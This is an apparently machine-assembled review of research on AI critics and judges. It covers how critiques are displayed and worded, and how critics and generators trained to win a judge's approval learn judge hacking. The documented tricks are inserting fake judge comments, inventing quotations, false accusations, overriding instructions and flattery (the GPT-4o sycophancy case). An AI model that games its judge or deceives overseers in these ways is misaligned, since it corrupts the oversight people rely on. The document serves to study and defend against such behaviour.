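These results suggest showing a critique in four stages, though none of these studies tested the full sequence. In the invented example below, a critic checks an AI's summary of a medical trial.

| Stage | What the judge sees | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The sentence "The drug halved deaths", highlighted | Reads it in context |
| Evidence | The trial's figures: 40 deaths among 1,000 patients on the drug, 50 among 1,000 on a placebo | Records whether the sentence is right, and how confident they are |
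| Reasoning | "40 is four-fifths of 50, so deaths fell by 20%" | Checks the argument and may revise the judgment |
| Verdict | "The sentence is wrong", with the critic's record on similar flags | Gives a final ruling and separately records whether they agree with the critic |

Showing the location first makes checking easier, because the judge does not have to search the whole summary. But it will not protect judges from a mistaken critic. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that highlighting had no notable effect on over-reliance among tutors and online workers. The evidence comes next because quotations helped Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers without making them worse when the AI was wrong. The judge then commits to a view before the critic's argument can influence it.

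Withholding the verdict is better supported by evidence than showing it last. Jain and colleagues showed each group all its information at once, so they did not test the order. If the evidence comes first and is enough to decide, the judge can stop there. For a mathematical proof or a logic problem, the judge has to check the argument itself, so it may be better to show the reasoning earlier.

A critic usually highlights only what it believes is a mistake, so the presence of a critique also reveals part of its verdict. Because Jain and colleagues' AI researched every sentence, the presence of quotations did not reveal whether it thought a sentence was wrong. A display could hide the critic's opinion by also highlighting some passages the critic considers sound, but judges would then have more to check.

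Evidence can be misleading if the critic chooses it. Jain and colleagues trained their AI to find the truth, but a critic rewarded for winning could select accurate quotations that leave out important context. The display should therefore let the author, or a second model, add evidence supporting the passage before the judge records a view.

Developers could test the display by randomly assigning each judge to see the four stages, the evidence alone, or the whole critique at once. They could then compare how often each group accepts valid flags and false alarms, and how long each group takes. They should repeat the test after judges have had several weeks of practice, since the display that works best for beginners may no longer help.

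## How the wording of a critique changes its effect

Two critics can find the same flaw and get different verdicts because they describe it differently. Some wording helps the recipient find, check and repair the flaw, while other wording only makes the critic sound right and can be just as persuasive when there is no flaw.

A change in wording improves a critique if it widens the gap between how often judges accept valid flags and how often they accept false alarms. A change that raises both rates by the same amount only makes the critic more persuasive.

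### Rhetoric in detective debates

In their October 2026 experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetoric can sway people who hear both sides. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. Each side spoke three times, first to present facts, then to argue, and finally to rebut. Neither side could invent evidence.

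The researchers made one plain debate for each of four stories. They then used one of four techniques to rewrite the arguments and rebuttals of either the correct or the incorrect side. They made two versions of each combination of story, technique and side, which gave 64 altered debates. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit.

| Technique | What the debater did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
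|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Ordered information to exploit the weight people give to what they read first | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used bad reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | Spoke for longer and added a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

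The overall shift was statistically significant, but no single technique's effect was, and the study was too small to rank the techniques. The 8.6-point shift is measured from a midpoint, so the gap between using a technique and facing one is about twice as large. The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when it used a technique and 50% when its opponent did.

The researchers showed each altered debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched towards the manipulated side and none switched away. They rewrote the debates that failed this test. The result shows that people can be swayed by rhetoric that has already swayed an AI, so ordinary jargon or padding may have less effect. The extra-length debates also gave judges another reason to believe one side, so adding length changed more than the wording.

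Judges in this study chose the right suspect only about half the time. The debates seem to have given them little basis for deciding on the merits, so rhetoric may matter less when the evidence is clearer.

Only 30% of those who read an altered debate could say afterwards which side was manipulated. These readers chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but the researchers asked about it after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

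Among the 242 people who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The gap may exist because some stories had clearer physical evidence. Researchers could test whether focusing on physical evidence improves accuracy by asking a random half of the judges to list it before they rule.

### Speaking first or last

The order of speakers seemed to matter even more than the rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But Liu and colleagues always had that side speak first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two stories may just have been easier to solve. A better test would vary the order within each story.

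An AI judge had the opposite preference. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 questions without settled answers, most of them moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winners. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker could answer everything the first had said and had the last word.

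The second speaker had the same advantages in the detective debates, but people tended to choose the first. The two experiments differ in their judges, questions and format, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrast.

If people favour whoever speaks first, critics usually start at a disadvantage, because the judge reads the author's work before any critique of it. Developers can measure this effect by having the author and critic write their statements without seeing each other's, then showing the statements to different judges in different orders. If the verdict depends on the order, it is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting the work.

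### Longer critiques look better

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, that isolated the effect of length more cleanly than the detective debates did. Researchers padded ten paper reviews without adding any criticism, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. The researchers then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version of one review.

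The padded reviews scored higher, averaging 4.29 out of 7 versus 3.73. The largest gain was in ratings of whether the review covered everything it should, although both versions covered the same things. This shows that even experienced reviewers can mistake length for thoroughness, so anyone who uses such ratings to choose or train a critic may end up with a wordier one. The experiment does not show that padding makes authors correct more errors, because the raters did not have to act on the reviews.

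### Asking critics to be specific

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial of whether AI feedback can make critiques more specific. The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews written for ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference. An AI system read each one and sent the reviewer private comments, which the reviewer could ignore.

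The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Most of its comments were about vagueness. If a reviewer complained that a figure was hard to understand, it prompted the reviewer to specify which parts were unclear. It suggested that a reviewer who called the experiments unconvincing name a more realistic test. The researchers instructed it not to propose new criticisms.

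Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The first figure leaves out 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because the system rated them as already good. If reviewers revised those at the control group's rate, the figure for all selected reviews would be about 24%, still two and a half times the control rate. An AI model estimated that reviewers used about 18% of the suggestions.

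Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had used more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the result applies to reviewers who follow the advice, and most did not. The revised reviews averaged about 80 words longer, which may have made them look better, although the padding in the NeurIPS experiment was about six times as long.

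Some revisions added substance. One reviewer had complained that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. After the feedback, the reviewer cited earlier work that avoided the assumption and asked the authors why they couldn't do the same. Another reviewer had complained that a paper tested only one type of visual task. The AI offered two sample questions about extending the method to other tasks, and the reviewer copied them word for word. The questions gave the authors something to answer but added no evidence of a flaw.

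When a reviewer had been selected for feedback, authors' replies were 6% longer and reviewers' replies were 5.5% longer. Papers with at least one selected review were accepted slightly more often than papers with none (32.3% against 30.8%), but the difference could be due to chance. Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer exchanges as greater engagement. They did not measure whether the criticisms became more accurate or whether authors fixed more flaws.

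In a trial with 354 students, reported in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), students wrote better revisions when their teaching assistants could use AI suggestions in writing feedback. But the AI helped the teaching assistants both phrase their comments and cover more of the marking criteria, so wording may not explain the improvement.

### Which comments programmers act on

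Software projects keep a public record of what happens to critiques. A programmer proposes a change, reviewers comment on particular lines, and the programmer edits the code or leaves it alone. Many reviewers are now AI systems.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 open-source projects. Developers resolved 75.5% of the comments that included replacement code they could apply directly, compared with 64.6% of the others. Including such code was the strongest predictor of whether developers resolved a comment, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for the comment's length and type of explanation, among other features. Clarity and relevance, as rated by another AI model, made little difference.

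This does not prove that adding a fix causes developers to act. Simple problems are easier for an AI reviewer to write replacement code for, and they are also easier for developers to fix. Counting resolved comments can also overstate how often developers act, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) used a stricter measure, counting a suggestion as adopted only if the final code had moved closer to it. By this standard, developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of 25,673 human ones. Yet when reviewing code written by people, AI reviewers identified a weakness and proposed a fix, without asking a question, in 87.7% of their comments, compared with 31.3% for human reviewers. Naming a weakness and proposing a fix is evidently not enough if the content of the critique is worse.

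The researchers also examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had discussed but not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were wrong, and in another 24.0% of cases the developer fixed the problem differently. The critique probably succeeded in those latter cases even though the developer didn't use its proposed fix, so counting only adopted suggestions understates how often a critic is useful.

Developers are also more likely to act on comments that point to a particular place in the code. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined four older AI tools. Developers acted on 6.5% and 19.2% of the comments from the two tools that attached comments to specific blocks of code, but 0.9% and 4.2% from the two that reviewed whole files. The tools differed in other ways too, so location may not explain the whole gap. Among AI comments that made a specific point, developers acted on 23.2% of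 those that were more than half code and 4.2% of those with no code.

Developers who were among the most experienced contributors to a project acted on 3.3% of such comments, compared with 16.1% for the least experienced. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) found a similar but weak pattern among peer reviewers. Experienced people may be more stubborn, or they may make fewer mistakes and know more about why the work is as it is.

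Cynthia and colleagues analysed 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved, and the developers' replies support the second explanation. In 114, the developer had in fact accepted the comment. In 112, the developer said the code was intentional, and in 67 the AI was wrong. For example, one AI reviewer warned that a check was missing when it was four lines above. These discussions may not be typical, because developers replied to only about 7% of unresolved comments.

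A critic can reduce the first kind of misunderstanding by stating what it thinks the code is supposed to do. If a comment begins "This function should reject empty names", a developer who wants to allow empty names can dismiss it in seconds.

### Severity and tone

None of these studies isolated the effect of labeling a flaw's severity, for example as minor or fatal, so that effect is unknown. A severity label could help recipients decide which flags to check first, but only if the critic uses it selectively. Describing the flaw's consequence is safer because the recipient can check it.

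The evidence on tone is also thin. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared writing feedback from an objective AI with feedback from mildly and strongly flattering ones. People added about 15 words to their drafts on average after objective feedback, compared with seven after mild flattery and nine after strong flattery. But the groups did not differ significantly in how extensively they revised or in the quality of their final text. A flattering AI may also mention fewer flaws, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tone.

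An unwelcome verdict can make a critique look worse to the author. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* compared pairs of reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The reviews in each pair were similar in length and had similar ratings from other people, but authors rated the favourable one 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale. Authors may have spotted mistakes that the other raters missed, but a gap this large makes authors' ratings a poor way to choose critics.

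### Critiques labelled as AI-written

Experimenters can test whether people discount an AI critic by giving them identical text with different labels. *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment* reports that people thought feedback was more useful when it was labeled as coming from a human instructor. They seemed to believe a human had invested more in it. But the label made no significant difference to how they engaged with the revision task.

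Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, found a similar difference between what people thought of feedback and what they did with it. They gave 273 trainee teachers a mathematics learning goal that contained three mistakes. Each participant read one piece of feedback, written by an expert, another trainee or an AI, guessed who had written it, and revised the goal. The guesses were not much better than chance. Participants rated the AI's feedback more highly when they thought a person had written it, but the number of suggestions they used was clearly linked only to the quality of the feedback, not to who they thought the author was. Because participants guessed the author rather than being told, something about the messages could have influenced both their guesses and their revisions.

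Labeling an argument as AI-written can make it less persuasive, as it did in one experiment described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels had no significant effect on persuasion among 1,601 Americans who read AI-written messages about public policy. The messages moved their opinions by 9.74 points on average, and nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

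People seem to like feedback less when they think an AI wrote it, but there is little evidence that they use it less. Developers should measure how many valid flags lead to corrections, because users' ratings could make an AI critic look less useful than it is. Developers also have little reason to hide that a critic is an AI. Recipients would learn more from the critic's record on similar flags than from whether it is labeled AI or human.

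### Why persuasive force is no sign of validity

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Their AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. An AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations to Save the Children.

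The AI's advantage seems to have come more from how much information it could produce quickly than from its style. When the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it.

The experiments measured whether people changed their minds or gave money, and neither outcome shows that the AI was right. Facts are a better reason to change one's mind than charm, but a large amount of information can include errors, leave out whatever helps the other side, or exceed what a judge has time to check. If a critic makes 30 claims and the judge can check three, the judge has to take the other 27 on trust. A protocol can limit this by allowing the critic only a few claims and asking for the most important first.

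A well-made argument is not a sign of sincerity. In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues had debater models argue both for and against their own earlier answers, then asked another model to compare each debater's two arguments on the same question. That model tended to rate the arguments against the debater's own answer as clearer and more relevant. But debaters won more often when they defended their original answer, so arguments that are rated higher can be less persuasive.

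### Rewriting a vague critique

Suppose an AI writes a report for a delivery company, and a critic responds: "The statistics on late parcels are seriously flawed and need to be redone." The critic may be right, but the company would have to check every figure to find out. A more useful version has six parts:

| Part | Rewritten critique |
|---|---|
| Location | Page 2, first sentence: "10% of our parcels arrive late." |
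| Claim | The correct figure is 6%. |
| Evidence | The north depot delivered 450 of its 9,000 parcels late (5%), and the south depot 150 of its 1,000 (15%). The report took the average of 5% and 15%, as if the depots were the same size. |
| Consequence | The report says the company has broken a contract that allows 8% of parcels to be late. It has not. |
| Test | Add up the late parcels and divide by all parcels: 600 ÷ 10,000. |
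| Suggested repair | Change 10% to 6% and remove the advice to pay compensation. |

The company can now confirm the error in a minute. It could also reject a false alarm more easily, because anyone with the delivery records can see whether the critic has misread the depots' figures, whereas "seriously flawed" is too vague to refute.

Stating the consequence instead of writing "seriously" lets the company judge for itself how much the error matters. If the contract allowed only 5% of parcels to be late, the figure would still be wrong, but the company would have broken the contract by either the wrong figure or the correct one.

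The repair is separate from the claim because the company may prefer another fix, such as reporting a figure for each depot. Anyone measuring the critic's success should count another fix as uptake too.

Most of the improvement in this version came from doing the calculation, so editing the original sentence alone could not have produced it. If a developer asks a model to make a vague critique more specific, the model may invent the missing details. The critic should leave blank any part it doesn't know.

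The six-part format is untested. A fair test would include false alarms written in the same format with plausible but wrong evidence, because a mistaken or dishonest critic would also supply such evidence. If the format leads judges to accept more of these false alarms too, some of its effect comes from making critiques look thorough.

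## What AI critics learn when rewarded for convincing a judge

Developers can tell an AI critic how to word its critiques or let it learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, each response gets a score called a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of response that scored well. A critic rewarded for convincing a judge will learn to use whatever convinces that judge, including bad arguments.

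Kenton and colleagues trained critics this way. In the game described earlier, the generator (the author model) and its critic split eight votes from a weaker judge that stays fixed during training, so their rewards always add up to one. If a critique cuts the generator's votes from six to two, the critic's reward rises from 0.25 to 0.75, whether the critique exposed a real mistake or persuaded the judge of an imaginary one.

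An honest critic's reward also falls as the generator improves. Suppose the generator gets 70 of 100 questions right. A critic that wins every vote on the 30 wrong answers and concedes the other 70 gets an average reward of 0.30. If it also attacks the right answers and wins a fifth of those votes, its average rises to 0.44. Once the generator gets 90 questions right, the honest critic averages only 0.10 and the dishonest one 0.28, nearly two-thirds of it from false alarms.

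### Training against a fixed judge

In a study published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. One model served as both generator and critic, under different instructions. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

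The method is meant for tasks without an answer key, so the researchers used the known answers only to measure its progress. For comparison, they also trained one generator with the same judge but no critic, and another with the known answers as its reward.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

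MCC = (A × D − B × C) / √((A + B)(A + C)(D + B)(D + C))

Here A is the number of right answers the judge approves, B the wrong answers it approves, C the right answers it rejects and D the wrong answers it rejects. The table applies the formula to an invented set of 100 answers, 75 of them right.

| Judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 85% | 0.58 |
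| Fooled by the generator | 75 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 77% | 0.25 |
| Fooled by the critic | 35 of 75 | 1 of 25 | 59% | 0.38 |

Like macro-F1, the MCC is low for a judge that approves almost everything. It also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, so it can reveal judge hacking by either player.

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training, and the generator's accuracy peaked and then declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak, which was also slightly higher (74.7% compared with 72.6%). Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

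The two-point gain in peak accuracy matters less than how long accuracy lasted, because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at the right moment. But accuracy may have lasted partly because training was slower. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter, and used only half of each batch to train the generator. A generator that changes more slowly will also take longer to learn how to fool the judge. A fairer test would train the generator without a critic at the same slow pace.

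Without a critic, the generator learned the crude trick of inserting comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not learn to insert such comments, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

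Judge hacking is sometimes harder to spot. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), models trained against AI judges on simpler mathematics problems won approval with ordinary wrong solutions, which a search for strange text would not have caught.

### How the critic won, and how word limits restrained it

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards length, a bias shared by people who review papers. They add in their summary of the work that the generator's accuracy collapsed. The generator gains nothing by giving correct answers if the critic wins regardless.

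The critic also has a built-in advantage because it sees the answer first and can tailor its attack, while the generator has to prepare for every possible attack.

The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits worked, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used more bold text and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think a debate will usually end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

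But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. To show that a proof misuses a theorem, a critic may have to state the theorem, identify the condition that fails, and trace the effect on the answer. "This step is unjustified" fits any limit but is much harder to check. Limiting the number of claims, and allowing more words for each, might prevent too many objections while leaving room for explanation, but the researchers did not test this.

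Even with the limits, the critic did not become honest. It learned to point out steps the generator had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether a number could be complex, which sometimes won a few votes. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it frequently conceded that an answer was right, but later it rarely did. A version instructed to argue against the generator ended up behaving the same way, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

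This may be acceptable for Kenton and colleagues, who discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer. They therefore don't require the critic to be truthful, and compare it to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. But someone who wants a critic to review finished work needs its flags to be right, and training that produces a good generator can also produce a critic that shouldn't be trusted.

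When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. The judge often accepted these claims. Letting the generator reply made the weakened judge focus more on the mathematics, and it became nearly as accurate as the normal judge with a critic alone. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

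As described earlier, a critic rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict improved only slowly. A noisy or stubborn judge may be one reason. The task may also have been unusually hard, because the critic had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones, and the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. Exposing a bad step does not show that the answer is wrong, so the judge may still have to solve the problem.

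### Two studies with different results

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics, using a weaker AI as the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the generator became more accurate, but that the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious critiques.

These two results are compatible. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, so being right raises the generator's chance of winning by 70 percentage points. Suppose the critic then learns to attack everything, and the judge rejects 98% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones. Being right still raises the generator's chance of winning by 38 points, so the generator can keep improving. But anyone who relied on the judge's verdicts would now reject most of the right answers.

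Kenton and colleagues cite the difficulty of the problems as an important difference. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems it was trained on, and they restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. A critic that faces mostly right answers has few real errors to find, so more of its possible reward comes from inventing them. The word limits may matter too, since Kenton and colleagues' critic also took over without them. Nobody has varied the difficulty and the limits separately.

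Gould and colleagues (2026), working with the research group Arcadia Alignment, found little benefit from making the critic more persuasive. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each answer, and recorded how a weaker judge rated every pairing. They could then imitate training without training any models, for example by picking the most damaging of ten critiques. The questions covered programming, visual puzzles and computer-checked proofs.

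On the programming questions, picking the answers the judge liked best lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding an ordinary critique removed this problem. Picking the most damaging critiques instead made almost no further difference on average, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

The effect varied between questions, which the average does not show. Stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, where they were better at finding an input that made the program fail. They made things worse on a question where even the best critic could not find such an input.

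In one example, a program must calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star, starting from the centre. The star has N arms, each M steps long. The program's formula is NM(NM + N − 1), which matches the only example in the problem. A weak critique tested two arms of length one, miscalculated the correct answer as 6, and concluded that the program was right because it also gave 6. The judge then put the program's chance of being right at 59%. A stronger critique used the same test but gave 4 as the correct answer, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

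Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, but the right answer is 5. The walker reaches one end in one step. Each attempt to reach the other end then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The stronger critique was right that the program fails on this input, but its evidence was false. The judge had to answer in one word, without written reasoning, so it had little chance to notice the error. Choosing critiques by their effect on a judge favours confident figures, which may do just as well when they are wrong.

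This method also cannot show what a critic would learn by practising on thousands of questions, because it only picks the best critique for each one. Kenton and colleagues found that training rewards carried over to new problems more readily when they came from a judge than when they came from known answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a trained critic can learn a trick that works on the judge across many questions.

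Training also gives the generator time to adapt to its critic. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic was no better than no critic. *RLAC* (2025) offers a possible reason. It trained a generator to write code while a critic proposed tests that the code might fail. When the critic stayed fixed, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. When the critic trained alongside the generator, that share stayed above 39%. But the generator's final accuracy differed by only about one percentage point.

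### Rewarding critics for being right

*RLAC* checks each critique so that the critic isn't rewarded for persuasion. For example, the generator writes a short biography and the critic names one fact that is probably wrong. An automated checker compares that fact with Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the generator earns 0. Otherwise, the generator earns 1 and the critic earns 0.

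A critic can also be rewarded for its overall verdict. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a coding agent's work will pass its tests, giving it +1 for a right prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The table compares a critic's rewards under these rules and under the debate game, assuming the judge's votes are unanimous.

| What the critic does | Debate game | Confirmed flaws only | Right verdict |
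|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies a real flaw and convinces the judge | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Identifies a real flaw but fails to convince the judge | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Invents a flaw in a right answer and convinces the judge | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Invents a flaw in a right answer but fails to convince the judge | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Agrees with a right answer, which the judge approves | 0 | Not allowed | +1 |

Rewards for confirmed flaws raised the share of correct facts in the biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact raised it slightly less, to 86.7%, and took more than five times as many checks. But the results depended on a reliable checker. When the researchers replaced its findings with random ones, a smaller model ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

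This rule neither rewards nor penalises a false alarm. To discourage weak flags, a developer could give the critic zero for staying silent and deduct k for each false alarm. A flag with probability p of being valid is then worth making if p − k(1 − p) is positive, which requires p to exceed k/(1 + k). With k = 1, the critic should flag only what is probably wrong. With k = 0.25, it should flag anything with more than a 20% chance of being wrong, which is the same threshold as for the programmer in the earlier example whose checks cost $10 and saved $50.

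A critic rewarded only for its verdict can succeed by correctly calling an answer wrong for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, identified this problem while training a model to grade mathematical proofs. The model listed the flaws in a proof and gave it a score. Its reward depended on how close that score was to an expert's, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while describing flaws that did not exist.

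They trained another model to judge whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score, then multiplied the grader's reward by that model's rating, so a correct score with worthless reasons earned nothing. The average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But these ratings came from the same model the grader had been trained to get high ratings from. Experts would have to rate the analyses to show that the improvement was real.

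### Rewarding a critic for agreeing

A critic that gains nothing by agreeing has a reason to attack correct answers. Allowing it to agree isn't enough to prevent this, as the critic that ignored its instructions showed. In other preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues let debates end in a draw, but this did no better than training without a critic.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding a critic based on how a generator revised its answer to a mathematics problem after reading the critique. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was right, the critic became too cautious and left many errors alone. When the critic earned 1 for a corrected answer but only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right, it became too aggressive and caused more right answers to be changed to wrong ones.

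A simple model helps explain both results. Suppose asking for a change fixes half of the wrong answers but always spoils right ones. With the simple reward, a critic should ask for a change only if it is more than 67% sure that the answer is wrong. With the lopsided reward, 29% is enough. Xi and colleagues also found that none of these rewards taught the critic to recognise both right and wrong answers, and that it got worse at one as it got better at the other.

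They solved this by first rewarding the critic only for correct verdicts, including agreement with right answers, and then adding the reward for successful revisions. One model's performance improved by 9.0% on the kinds of task it had trained on and 5.7% on others. *ReCrit* (2026) uses a single reward with a similar aim. The critic gets 1 if a wrong answer is corrected and 0.6 if a right answer stays right, but loses 1 if a right answer becomes wrong.

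All these alternatives need a source of truth, such as tests, Wikipedia, expert scores or known answers, whereas the debate game needs only a judge. That is its main attraction for tasks such as open-ended research. Developers could combine the two approaches by having experts check a random sample of critiques. If they check one critique in 20, and a successful false alarm can earn the critic a reward of 1, the penalty for getting caught must be more than 20 for false alarms to lose reward on average. Such a large penalty could also discourage valid but uncertain flags, so it should apply only to clear fabrications, such as false quotations.

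A reward that favours honesty in theory can still fail in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play prover-estimator debate, the game in which an estimator assigns a probability to each of the prover's claims. They based the rewards on the theory, but the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. The models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

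### What this means for human judges

None of these experiments trained a critic with human judges, which would be hard because training requires an enormous number of verdicts. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to supply the rewards, while people design the rules and audit the results. The findings are most relevant to that arrangement.

It is unclear whether people would resist a trained critic better than AI judges do. They would probably notice an answer that pretends to be the judge, but might be just as vulnerable to a long critique or an invented quotation. The AI judges in these experiments also resembled the models they judged. Kenton and colleagues, whose judge and generator had similar designs and training data, warn that people overseeing a much more capable AI may fail in different ways. Carro and colleagues found that ordinary debate helped people more than it helped weaker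 AI judges, but this doesn't settle the question because their debaters had not been trained to exploit either.

Training AI debaters to win can make them more useful to a judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), this training raised the accuracy of the judge, also an AI model, by four percentage points. The judge answered questions about a text it could see only through the debaters' quotations.

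Researchers could study human judges without using their verdicts to train a critic. They could save copies of a critic at several points in its training against an AI judge, then show people each copy's critiques of answers already known to be right or wrong. If people accept more false alarms from the later copies but no more valid flags, the critic has learned ways of misleading the AI judge that also mislead people.

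## Who has to act on a red team's findings

Everyone in a company can agree that a red team's finding is true and still do nothing about it. Suppose a red team tests a bank's new chatbot by pretending to be bank employees, and the chatbot reveals customers' account details in 3 of every 1,000 attempts. Nobody disputes the transcripts, but the engineers who trained the model think the app should filter such requests, while the app's developers think the model needs retraining. As a result, nobody is responsible for fixing the leak and the fix has no deadline, whereas the launch has both a person in charge and a date. The bank also never decided what leak rate would stop a launch, so managers who want to go ahead can decide that 3 in 1,000 is small.

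The launch date is a bigger problem when the people deciding don't bear the full cost of a mistake. Suppose a month's delay would cost $1 million and prevent a 10% chance of $20 million in damage. The delay is worthwhile because it prevents an average of $2 million in damage. But if the team that decides will answer for only a quarter of the damage, its own expected loss from launching is $0.5 million, which is less than the cost of delaying, so launching looks better. More proof of the flaw won't help, because the team already believes it exists.

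### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update despite a warning from its own testers.

The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

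Before the launch, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. Experts also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while and had researchers studying related problems, but its release process did not test for it.

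OpenAI then had to choose between favorable test results and a few experts' unease. It launched because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison also thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the experts (Willison, 2025).

The A/B test was poor evidence against sycophancy because people often like flattery. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the update was too flattering, and that users like 80% of flattering updates and 60% of sound ones. A good result would then raise the chance that the update was too flattering to 36% (0.24 ÷ 0.66), so it should have made OpenAI slightly more worried.

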